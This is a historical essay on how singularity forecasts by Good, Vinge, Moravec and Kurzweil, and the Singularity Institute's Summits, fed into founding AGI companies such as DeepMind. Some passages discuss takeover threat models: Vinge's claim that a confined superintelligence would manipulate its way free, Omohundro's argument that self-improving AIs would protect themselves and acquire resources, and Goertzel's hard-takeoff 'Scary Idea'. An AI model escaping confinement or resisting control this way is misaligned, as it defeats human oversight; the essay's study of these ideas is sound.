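# Singularity forecasts and the founding of the first AGI companies

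## The forecasts, and how a forecast can recruit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people typically can. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists predicted such machines long before any company set out to build one, and from the 1990s a few of them gave dates. Some of the same writers warned that the outcome could be catastrophic. Some of their readers and conference guests went on to found or finance the first AGI companies, starting with DeepMind in London in 2010. This order of events suggests that predictions of AGI drew people into building it, in which case some writers who meant to warn of a danger also helped bring it closer.

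A superintelligence would go beyond AGI and be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline, whether it gives a single date or probabilities over many dates. They also distinguish capability work, which is research or investment meant to make AI systems more powerful, from safety work, which is research meant to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. A reader who comes to believe a forecast may take up either or both.

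A forecast's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a student reads a book about AGI and founds an AGI company ten years later. If someone else would have founded much the same company a year after that without the book, then the book brought such companies forward by one year, even if the founder sincerely credits it.

### Good and Vinge

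The argument behind most later forecasts comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

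The fear of losing control to machines was older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Turing in 1951 expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Good's tone was more eager. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*). So one of the founding statements of the intelligence explosion was also an appeal to build the machine soon.

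Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name and a date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) was written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge took the word from John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had spoken of technical progress approaching some "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, but Vinge meant mainly the arrival of minds greater than human ones, after which existing ways of thinking about the future would no longer apply. He saw four routes to it: computers that wake up, computer networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on hardware's steady improvement. Enthusiasts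 had spent thirty years predicting that AI was thirty years away, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." His range was later than the forecast of Good, whom he quoted and who had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.

Vinge's essay warned that superhuman machines could cause the physical extinction of the human race. He did not believe that engineers could keep such a machine safe by locking it up. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

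He applied the same reasoning to governments. Even if every government understood the threat and feared it deeply, he argued, work would continue, because advances in automation bring such compelling economic, military and artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Yet he also wrote that people would start the process and were free to set its initial conditions, even though they could not stop it. A young programmer could finish the essay believing that superhuman AI would arrive within a working lifetime, that it might kill everyone, that no law would prevent it, and that those who got there early might have some influence over how it went. Together, those beliefs would be a strong reason to start a laboratory.

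### Moravec's count of the brain

Vinge relied on Hans Moravec for his hardware trend. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been trying to work out how much computing a brain does. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so Moravec put its power at 100 million MIPS.

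Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a loose check, because that efficiency is just the ratio of the two numbers and nobody had measured it separately.

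Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of a human brain, but he thought no owner would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when real humans were so plentiful. AI research would have to wait until the same power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s on the trend he had plotted. The AGI companies later did what Moravec had ruled out and spent fortunes on computers to build general-purpose AI. His date depended on an assumption about how much people would be willing to pay, and a persuasive forecast can change that amount.

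### Kurzweil's method

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built businesses in text and speech recognition, brought the hardware argument to a large audience with two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The earlier book uses the story of the chessboard in which each square holds twice as many grains as the one before. In the extracts that Book Excerptise reproduces, Kurzweil counts about thirty-two doublings of computer power since the 1940s and concludes that the first half of the board is full. On the second half, each doubling adds more than all the previous squares combined. According to the publisher's blurb, computers would pass the human brain in memory and computing ability by 2020.

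By 2005 Kurzweil had settled on the two dates he is best known for. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. A computer passes the Turing test if a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil later went to work at Google, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel.

His method takes three steps. Fit an exponential curve to the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Estimate how much computation the brain performs. Then solve for the year in which the curve reaches the estimate. If computing power doubles at a constant rate, the last step is one line:

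t = d × log₂(B/C)

Here C is the computing power the money buys now, B is the brain estimate, d is the number of years one doubling takes, and t is the number of years to wait. Computers must become B/C times more powerful. That takes log₂(B/C) doublings, and multiplying by d converts the doublings into years.

Kurzweil supplies the numbers in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the second book. His curve for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

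log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2005 it gives a C of about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second. Kurzweil takes B as 10¹⁶, the power needed to imitate what each region of the brain does, and d, the doubling time, as one year. The ratio B/C is 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, which gives a date of 2022 or 2023. Kurzweil's own answer is "around the year 2023". The doubling time on his curve falls from about 1.1 years in 2005 to 0.9 in 2023, so one year is a fair average.

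Changing the inputs exposes the method's weak points. The table gives the year in which $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computation, with the same starting value of 5 × 10¹⁰ in 2005 in every case.

| Brain estimate B (calculations per second) | d = 6 months | d = 1 year | d = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2010 | 2016 | 2021 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2014 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2026 | 2036 |
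| 10¹⁹ | 2019 | 2033 | 2046 |

The top row uses Moravec's figure, counting each of his instructions as one calculation. The bottom row uses Kurzweil's higher estimate, for a simulation of the behaviour of every neuron and connection. Raising B tenfold always adds 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years at one doubling a year. Changing d by half a year matters far more, because the change applies to each of the 17.6 doublings and shifts the date by almost nine years. Kurzweil's brain estimate would have had to be wrong by a factor of about 450 to shift the date that far.

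Kurzweil used this to answer an objection in a panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). The critic Edward Rothstein argued that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a million by seventeen, and a billion by twenty-six. The formula gives ten, twenty and thirty years if the doubling time d is fixed at one year, but he expected doublings to speed up. The reply's arithmetic is sound, and it explains why doubts about the brain's complexity made so little impression on him.

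But it holds only while the doubling continues. Vinge had considered the same worry in 1993. Some scientists suspected that single neurons did so much computing that machines were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, which by the formula would mean about 33 more years. Vinge concluded instead that the hardware curve might flatten first, because engineers would fail to automate the design of increasingly complicated chips, and that the singularity might then never come.

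The rate of doubling was also a matter of judgement. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil wrote that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He explained the acceleration with what he called the law of accelerating returns. In a simple version, V is the computing power that a unit of money buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power available, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is Good's loop, in which better machines help to design better machines, with human engineers still involved. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the exponent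 itself grows exponentially, which gives the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to his data.

Passing a Turing test would take software as well as hardware, and in Edge's *The Singularity* Kurzweil concedes that the software was "more controversial" than the machines. He expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's own methods in time, since the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling every year or so. He therefore predicted that cheap hardware in the early 2020s would be followed by human-level AI by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds a gap in the software part of the argument. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing fast, but he never translated that growth into years or compared it with the hardware curve, so his argument does not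 guarantee that the software would arrive on time. AGI builders eventually trained large neural networks on data instead, without first decoding the brain.

The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation. Kurzweil put the capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, assuming ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He estimated that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much capacity, and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion, since on the same figures new machines would already match humanity in the early 2030s. The book's own numbers also don't quite agree, since the curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* reaches 10²⁶ for $1,000 in about 2049.

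*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, traces the word singularity to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Kurzweil's curve has no such point, because it is a double exponential, which gets steep but stays finite in every year. In his appendix he shows that a law such as dW/dt = W² would reach infinity at a definite time. He sets that law aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The year 2045 is when his curve reaches a level he thought large enough to count as a transformation, so a reader who chose a different level would get a different year from the same curve.

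### How such predictions have fared

The fullest review of these forecasts is *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014). It draws on a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which two people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had collected. MIRI is itself part of this history, as the nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for the experts' predictions and 27 for the non-experts'. Neither group was converging on a date, and the experts' predictions were not visibly different from the non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the predictions that had already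 failed showed the same pattern.

With a spread that wide, most of the dates must be wrong, and there is no way to tell which. The spread also fits what psychologists know about expert judgement. Experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone predicting AGI gets no feedback until it arrives. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is steady effort by many engineers, which produces predictable progress, as with faster chips, while the timing of new ideas is unpredictable. Most forecasts from hardware trends assume that AGI needs only grind once the machines are fast enough, and a reader who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the date.

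Kurzweil did better than most in the same review, at least on one test. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements: 27 percent true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false, 32 percent false, and the rest unclassifiable. The reviewers called the 42 percent rated true or weakly true impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and some failed for that reason. A second group of volunteers, working without random order or blinding, was harsher and judged 57 percent false or weakly false.

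Kurzweil scored much higher in assessments he commissioned himself, with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded from the contrast that his model of continuing exponential trends deserved more attention than his personal judgement. They rejected the broader form of the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil extended back over the evolution of life. A meteor or a worse plague could have shifted that timetable by centuries or millions of years, and they found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the broader law. A ten-year score on consumer technology is also weak evidence about his forecast for 2029, because predicting how cheaper computers will change consumer products is different from predicting when a computer will think.

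A forecast can be persuasive despite all this, and one that readers can work out for themselves spreads further than an expert's hunch. A reader in 2000 could not check whether 2029 was right, but could follow the curve, repeat the division and get the same date.

### Five ways a forecast can recruit

A forecast recruits most directly by influencing career choices. A student of twenty-five has perhaps forty working years ahead. A forecast of AGI in 2150 gives that student nothing in particular to do, while a forecast of 2029 puts the event in mid-career and makes now look like the time to start. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was one reader who took Kurzweil's curves this way. Forecasters' habit of placing AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever its causes, puts the event at about the point in a career where an ambitious graduate would want it.

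Forecasts also bring people together. Around 2000, someone who took AGI seriously was likely to be the only such person in their department. A book with an unusual thesis helps its readers recognise one another, and they can meet on a mailing list or at a conference. The Singularity Institute held one such conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. Forecasts can have this effect even if their dates are wrong, because people who meet through a shared mistaken belief can still found a company or start a safety project together.

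Once a company exists, its stated belief in AGI filters who joins. When most researchers in the field don't take building AGI seriously, a company that announces this goal will put off most applicants and attract a few who already wanted to work on nothing else. Those few may accept lower pay and a greater risk of failure. Because they were selected for agreeing about the future, they may also be slow to notice if they are wrong about it.

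Investors need a different kind of persuasion, because a laboratory that plans years of research before any product is ordinarily a poor investment. A forecast can offer them a return large enough to justify a small chance of success, and soon enough to wait for. Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns fundamentally an economic theory, and a financier could read it as one. In the formula above, C is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. A backer who spends a thousand times as much gets a thousand times the computing power at once, which would otherwise take about ten years at one doubling a year. If hardware is what holds AGI back, a forecast that attracts investment can therefore bring AGI about earlier than the date it gives.

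The last way a forecast can recruit is through rivalry. Anyone who believes that AGI is near, and that whoever builds it first will have great power over what follows, has a reason to hurry as soon as a competitor appears. People can hurry out of fear as well as greed. A person who thinks AGI may end in disaster can reason, from Vinge's own premises, that someone will build it regardless and that a careful builder is better than a careless one. Each new entrant then seems to confirm this reasoning to the next. In this way, a warning may recruit more strongly than a promise, because it attracts people who are afraid of who else might get AGI as well as people who want it.

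All five accounts face the same objection. Everyone could see that the price of computing was falling, and this may have convinced the forecasters and the founders separately. In that case, the books and the companies would have appeared in the same order and shown the same enthusiasm, even though the books had caused little.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Sociologists call the stronger possibility a self-fulfilling prophecy. Robert Merton coined the term in 1948 for a belief that is false when people adopt it and becomes true because they act on it, like the rumour of insolvency that ruins a sound bank. Sociologists of technology have since found milder versions in engineering, where a public promise about a future product becomes a target that firms are afraid to miss.

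Their standard example is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Vinge told Lightspeed, a science-fiction magazine, that it was an observation about the past that people had "turned around as an extrapolation about the future". Chipmakers also used it to plan. Moravec writes that the postwar pace, a doubling of computer capacity every two years, became "an industry given". Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it, and those that fell behind lost business. Kurzweil considered the objection that the law was merely a self-fulfilling prophecy. He replied that expectation cannot be the whole explanation, because similar exponential trends appear in technologies where nobody had noticed one. Moravec and Kurzweil can both be right, since expectations may have helped chipmakers coordinate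 progress that physics and demand had already made possible.

AGI is a harder case because nobody in 2000 had a plan for it comparable to the chip industry's. A chipmaker in 1990 had a good idea of what the next generation of chips required, and suppliers knew from a shared schedule when their parts had to be ready. A forecast could bring people and money to AGI, but whether they would make progress depended on ideas that no one yet had.

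Marc Stiegler, a science-fiction author, has recalled that he and Vinge left some stories unwritten for fear that someone would act on them. This is one man's memory, and it does not show that any reader would have done so. It does suggest that people inside the circle saw that a forecast could recruit, and that the idea did not originate with later critics.

### Ranking the evidence

Unreliable memory is the main difficulty in a history like this one. Armstrong and colleagues judged each prediction by its original wording and ignored later glosses because, they note, people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along. The same caution applies when founders explain, after their company has succeeded, which book led them to start it.

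Documents from the time therefore rank first as evidence: dated essays, theses, emails, conference programmes and funding records. A pitch to an investor, however, shows what a founder thought would persuade, which may differ from what the founder believed. Later testimony, whether in interviews, memoirs or court, ranks second. It carries more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest or matches a document the speaker did not control. Hearsay, meaning one person's report of what motivated another, ranks last and cannot establish anything without support from the other two.

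## The Singularity Institute and its Summit, 1996 to 2012

Some of Vinge's keenest readers found one another on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who expected technology to free humans from ageing, death and the limits of their own brains. Its members debated Vinge's singularity for two weeks in September 1998, and Vinge took part. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, examined a popular analogy in which a superhuman mind is to a person as a person is to an insect. If it held, any attempt to understand such minds would be hopeless. The economist Robin Hanson also joined the debate, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was still in his teens.

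Yudkowsky took up the idea of the singularity in 1996 and wanted to make it come sooner. In March 1999 a separate mailing list opened for people who shared that aim. According to the founding notice, *LIST* (1999), these "Singularitarians" wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". The list was for specific projects and immediate choices, not for general debate about the future.

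Yudkowsky (2000) made *The Plan to Singularity* public on 1 January 2000, calling it the first attempt to sketch a complete path. Volunteers would develop AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and change, and this would start an AI industry that led to the singularity. His announcement, *SITE* (2000), gave a target date of 2010, provided that work began soon. Yudkowsky meant this date as a deadline, whereas Vinge's dates had been predictions. He wrote that he did not mean the plan as speculation: "I intend to spend my life making it real." Few documents show so plainly how a forecast led someone to take up the work, because he wrote the plan at the time and was asking others to join him.

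In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose was to speed up the development of AI. The staff would try to bring about the intelligence explosion Good had described by working on "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had assumed that a machine far more intelligent than people would also know better than they did what was right. If there were moral truths, the machine would discover them and act on them, so the sooner it arrived the better. Within about a year of founding the institute, he had lost confidence in this. A machine pursues whatever goals its design gives it, and greater intelligence makes it better at achieving those goals but doesn't improve them. A seed AI built with careless goals could rewrite itself to become immensely powerful and still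 keep them. If so, it was dangerous to hurry the machine's arrival, which was what the institute had been founded to do.

Yudkowsky later told this story as an account of his own mistakes in a series of essays, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). People have less reason to invent errors than successes, and an early notice from the institute fits his account. In that notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed "Friendly AI" beside seed AI among the subjects under study and added that the institute was beginning to evangelise it to others in the field. A friendly AI would have benevolent goals and keep them however much it changed itself.

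The new aim meant that the institute now had to design the machine's goals before building it. It also made the institute cautious about publishing. In 2011 its staff explained that releasing general knowledge about how to build AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission.

But the institute still expected an intelligence explosion and still meant to build the AI itself. Nova's blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted the institute's description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A month later, Emerson (2004) used the milder phrase "humane AI research" in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. In 2011 the staff still defined their mission as getting friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, and expected the eventual project to cost several million dollars a year.

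The institute kept this intention after it changed its name to MIRI. MIRI (2014) published a conversation about strategy in which Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of friendliness, so the mission was to "just go do it". He saw little hope in handing safety results to another AGI project just before disaster, because its builders would need to have worked with the right level of concern from the start. He added that the builders did not have to be MIRI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of those questioning him and doubted that safety had to be designed into every component.

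Friendly AI was therefore both safety work and capability work. People could support it because they feared AGI or because they were eager for it, and the institute accommodated both groups.

### Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had co-founded PayPal, met Yudkowsky in 2005 and began funding the institute that year, as it started operating in Silicon Valley.

The best figures for the institute's finances come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who interviewed its staff in early 2011 and published his notes. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and Thiel gave $250,000 of this, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year and the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000. A programme for visiting fellows, most of whom worked for little more than room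 and board, cost about $15,000 a month. These were rough estimates given in conversation, but they are consistent with the institute's gross receipts for 2009, which the chief operating officer later gave by email as $631,794.

These sums are tiny by the standards of the companies that followed. They paid for essays, some theoretical research and a community, but could not have paid for a serious attempt to build AGI. Any large effect the institute had on capability work must have come through the people it reached, most of them at its conference.

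### The Summit

The institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit in 2006. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) announced the first as a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May, organised by the institute and the university's Symbolic Systems Program. The hall seated about 1,800, according to the listing by michaelroyames (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford*. The Summit moved to San Francisco in 2007 and San Jose in 2008, then alternated between New York and San Francisco until 2012. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance in 2007 at about 600. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute's page on the conference, gives the usual attendance as over 800.

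Bailey, the science correspondent of Reason magazine, saw builders, forecasters and people worried about AI speak at the 2007 Summit. Peter Voss, who ran the company Adaptive A.I., said that AIs would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente was working on AGI, wanted to raise AI "babies" in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where human players would teach them. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general, because world economic output and life expectancy had been growing at steady rates. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, which could make them dangerous competitors to people.

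Bailey also considered whether anyone should build such machines. He doubted that governments could stop every dangerous person from building AI in secret, and concluded that everyone should support the institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first and hope they succeeded.

The opposite conclusion, that governments should restrain the technology, was less prominent on the programme. A few days before the first Summit, Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker would advocate government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested James Hughes, the director of a technology-ethics institute, as the obvious choice. Hughes spoke the following year and proposed that if AIs turned out to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own them.

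The organisers wanted investors to come. In a press release for the New York Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) offered participants the chance to "network with strategic business leaders" and listed venture capital among the subjects. Thiel was one of the speakers on a panel called "Venture capitalism". Forbes (2009) reported that the speakers were doing their best to persuade technology investors to "open their wallets". Two years earlier Barney Pell had spoken on the architecture, development and funding of advanced general intelligence, on the same programme as the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson.

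MIRI's page and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* together give about 150 sessions over the seven years. Going by their titles, about a fifth were about how to build or measure machine intelligence, including by copying the brain. About a seventh were about whether or when the singularity would come, and about a tenth were about the dangers of AI or how to make it safe. More than half were about other subjects, such as longevity, genetics, nanotechnology, human reasoning or economics. These shares are rough because many titles fit under more than one heading, but any reasonable sorting would put more sessions under building AI than under its dangers. In 2008 no title concerned loss of control over AI, and the closest to a warning was Marshall Brain's talk on robots and unemployment.

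### The 2010 programme

The Summit held on 14 and 15 August 2010 at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco matters most to this history because Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in the year they co-founded DeepMind. The two lists of talks contain 22 sessions in total.

| Subject, by title | Sessions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building or measuring machine intelligence | 6 | Hassabis on neuroscience and machine learning as a route to AGI; Legg on universal measures of intelligence; Kurzweil on how to build a mind |
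| When it will be possible | 1 | A debate between Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray on whether people will soon emulate biological systems |
| Making AI safe | 1 | The roboticist David Hanson on why characters are the key to friendly AI |
| Other subjects | 14 | Brain–machine interfaces; regeneration in mice; animal intelligence; energy; scientific consensus |

The official theme was "intelligence augmentation", which explains the many talks on bodies and brains. Some talks also included forecasts that their titles don't mention. Kurzweil's talk is counted here as one about building, but in it he said that a full simulation of the human brain was only two decades away.

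The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* described the opening reception, in a San Francisco apartment borrowed from Thiel. Vassar told the reporter about two competing scenarios. In one, "you and everyone you love are going to be killed by robots", and in the other, you live forever. He said clever people could argue for either, so it was worth paying attention. A listener could believe him and still conclude that AGI should be built, stopped or made safe.

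Hassabis, who was much calmer, told The Independent that he was interested in the singularity but was not a singularitarian, and that he found the whole thing "a bit Californian". He thought AI was so far from being dangerous or sentient that researchers needed to do much more work before they could analyse the dangers properly. He expected "amazing breakthroughs by 2020" and wanted to create a laboratory where computer scientists and neuroscientists worked together.

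Hassabis already had that goal when he came to San Francisco. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, published before his talk, he dated his move from game AI to AGI to 2005. He had then taken a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he thought it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint. The Summit gave him an audience that already took AGI seriously, and it gave him and Legg a chance to meet Thiel, who would soon invest in their company. In Hassabis's case, the evidence that the Summit connected founders with investors is much better than the evidence that it changed their ambitions.

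One visitor from outside the field came away from the San Jose Summit convinced that omitting the singularity from a long-term business plan would increasingly be a sign of incompetence, and said so in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008). The Summits also gave the institute's online followers a place to meet. Dozens of readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, gathered during the 2009 Summit in New York.

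### Recruits to safety

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest case of recruitment to the safety side. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, failed to find one, and become a donor. They were trying to impress a sceptical charity evaluator, so their story needs corroboration, and Tallinn's actions provide some. In December 2010 he lent his name to a $125,000 fundraising drive for the institute, and he spoke at the Summits of 2011 and 2012.

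The cosmologist Max Tegmark also spoke at the 2011 Summit, on the future of life seen from a cosmic perspective. In 2014 he and Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and funds research on the risks of AI. Their appearance on the same programme doesn't prove that the Summit caused the institute's founding, and Hassabis's talk doesn't prove that it caused DeepMind's. But the evidence is of the same kind, so if the Summit deserves credit for helping DeepMind, it deserves similar credit for helping the institute.

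Other careers are harder to assign to one side. The 2012 programme included a session with holders of Thiel's fellowships for young people, including Christopher Olah, who became known for research on what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong spoke at the same Summit, the last under the institute, about how people predict AI and how reliable their forecasts are. He and his colleagues published a review of the subject two years later.

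### OpenCog and the "Scary Idea"

The institute also helped one capability project directly. In 2008, it and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the seed funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from software that Novamente had developed. Yudkowsky had known of Goertzel's work for years and had given a talk at an earlier company of Goertzel's in 2000. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The arrangement faded after Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Vassar, and the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus.

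Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, called the institute's support "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground". He was attacking the institute's views and had little reason to flatter it, so the help was real. But it probably had little effect on the arrival of AGI, since the companies that later led the field did not build on OpenCog.

Comments on a blog post Goertzel had written about his own AI work provoked the attack. Many came from people influenced by the institute, which had been helping to fund OpenCog two years earlier. They hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

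Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design that is provably safe, is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He complained that he could not find a clear argument for it written down anywhere, so he assembled one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine given roughly human values might soon drift into something with little respect for the real ones.
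3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it, which people in the field call a hard takeoff.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will very probably lead to a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

He granted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first premise fairly plausible. He disputed the second, arguing that human values had taken many forms and changed over history, which suggested that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected machines to approach that level gradually. He saw no way yet to estimate the odds of the fourth premise. He wrote that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing that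 it is likely.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which scientists may revise, and a proof about goals requires a mathematically exact definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He had sketched one design that might come closer to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He proposed instead to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot helpers, study their ethics by experiment, and only then decide whether to continue, pause or build an AI guardian to watch over the others. Waiting could also lead to deaths, since many people were dying every day of conditions that advanced AI might cure.

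The dispute is mainly about whether builders will get a warning. If machines approach human level slowly, experiments on weak systems can teach their makers how to handle strong ones, and Goertzel's plan looks like ordinary science. But the experiments themselves are dangerous if a system can go from harmless to uncontrollable before anyone reacts. Neither side had evidence that could settle this in 2010. Goertzel was right that showing an outcome is possible doesn't justify calling it "highly likely", but his own plan relied on gradual progress, which he expected but also had no proof of.

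The institute's supporters replied first, on the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One commenter defended a version of Goertzel's optimism, arguing that a truly intelligent machine would see the long-run benefits of cooperating with people. In economics, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a less able partner. Others answered that this assumes the stronger party cannot take the weaker one apart and use the material to make a better partner, which a superintelligence might be able to do. This is a good reply to the claim that cooperation would always benefit the machine, but it does not show that such a machine was likely to appear suddenly.

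In January 2012, Goertzel and the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed their views directly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Muehlhauser began with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. Later that year, in response to another critic, he conceded something close to Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument, writing that the institute had not answered some objections in "clear argumentative writing".

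Goertzel had accepted the forecast, spoken at the Summits, taken the institute's money and listened to its warnings, but he kept trying to build AGI. He believed AGI was nearly inevitable, as do many people who fear it. The warnings could have stopped him only if he had also believed that his own project was likely to be the fatal one.

### What GiveWell made of it

The other critic was Karnofsky. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post he wrote that June, he said he believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not believe that giving money to the institute was a good way to help. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

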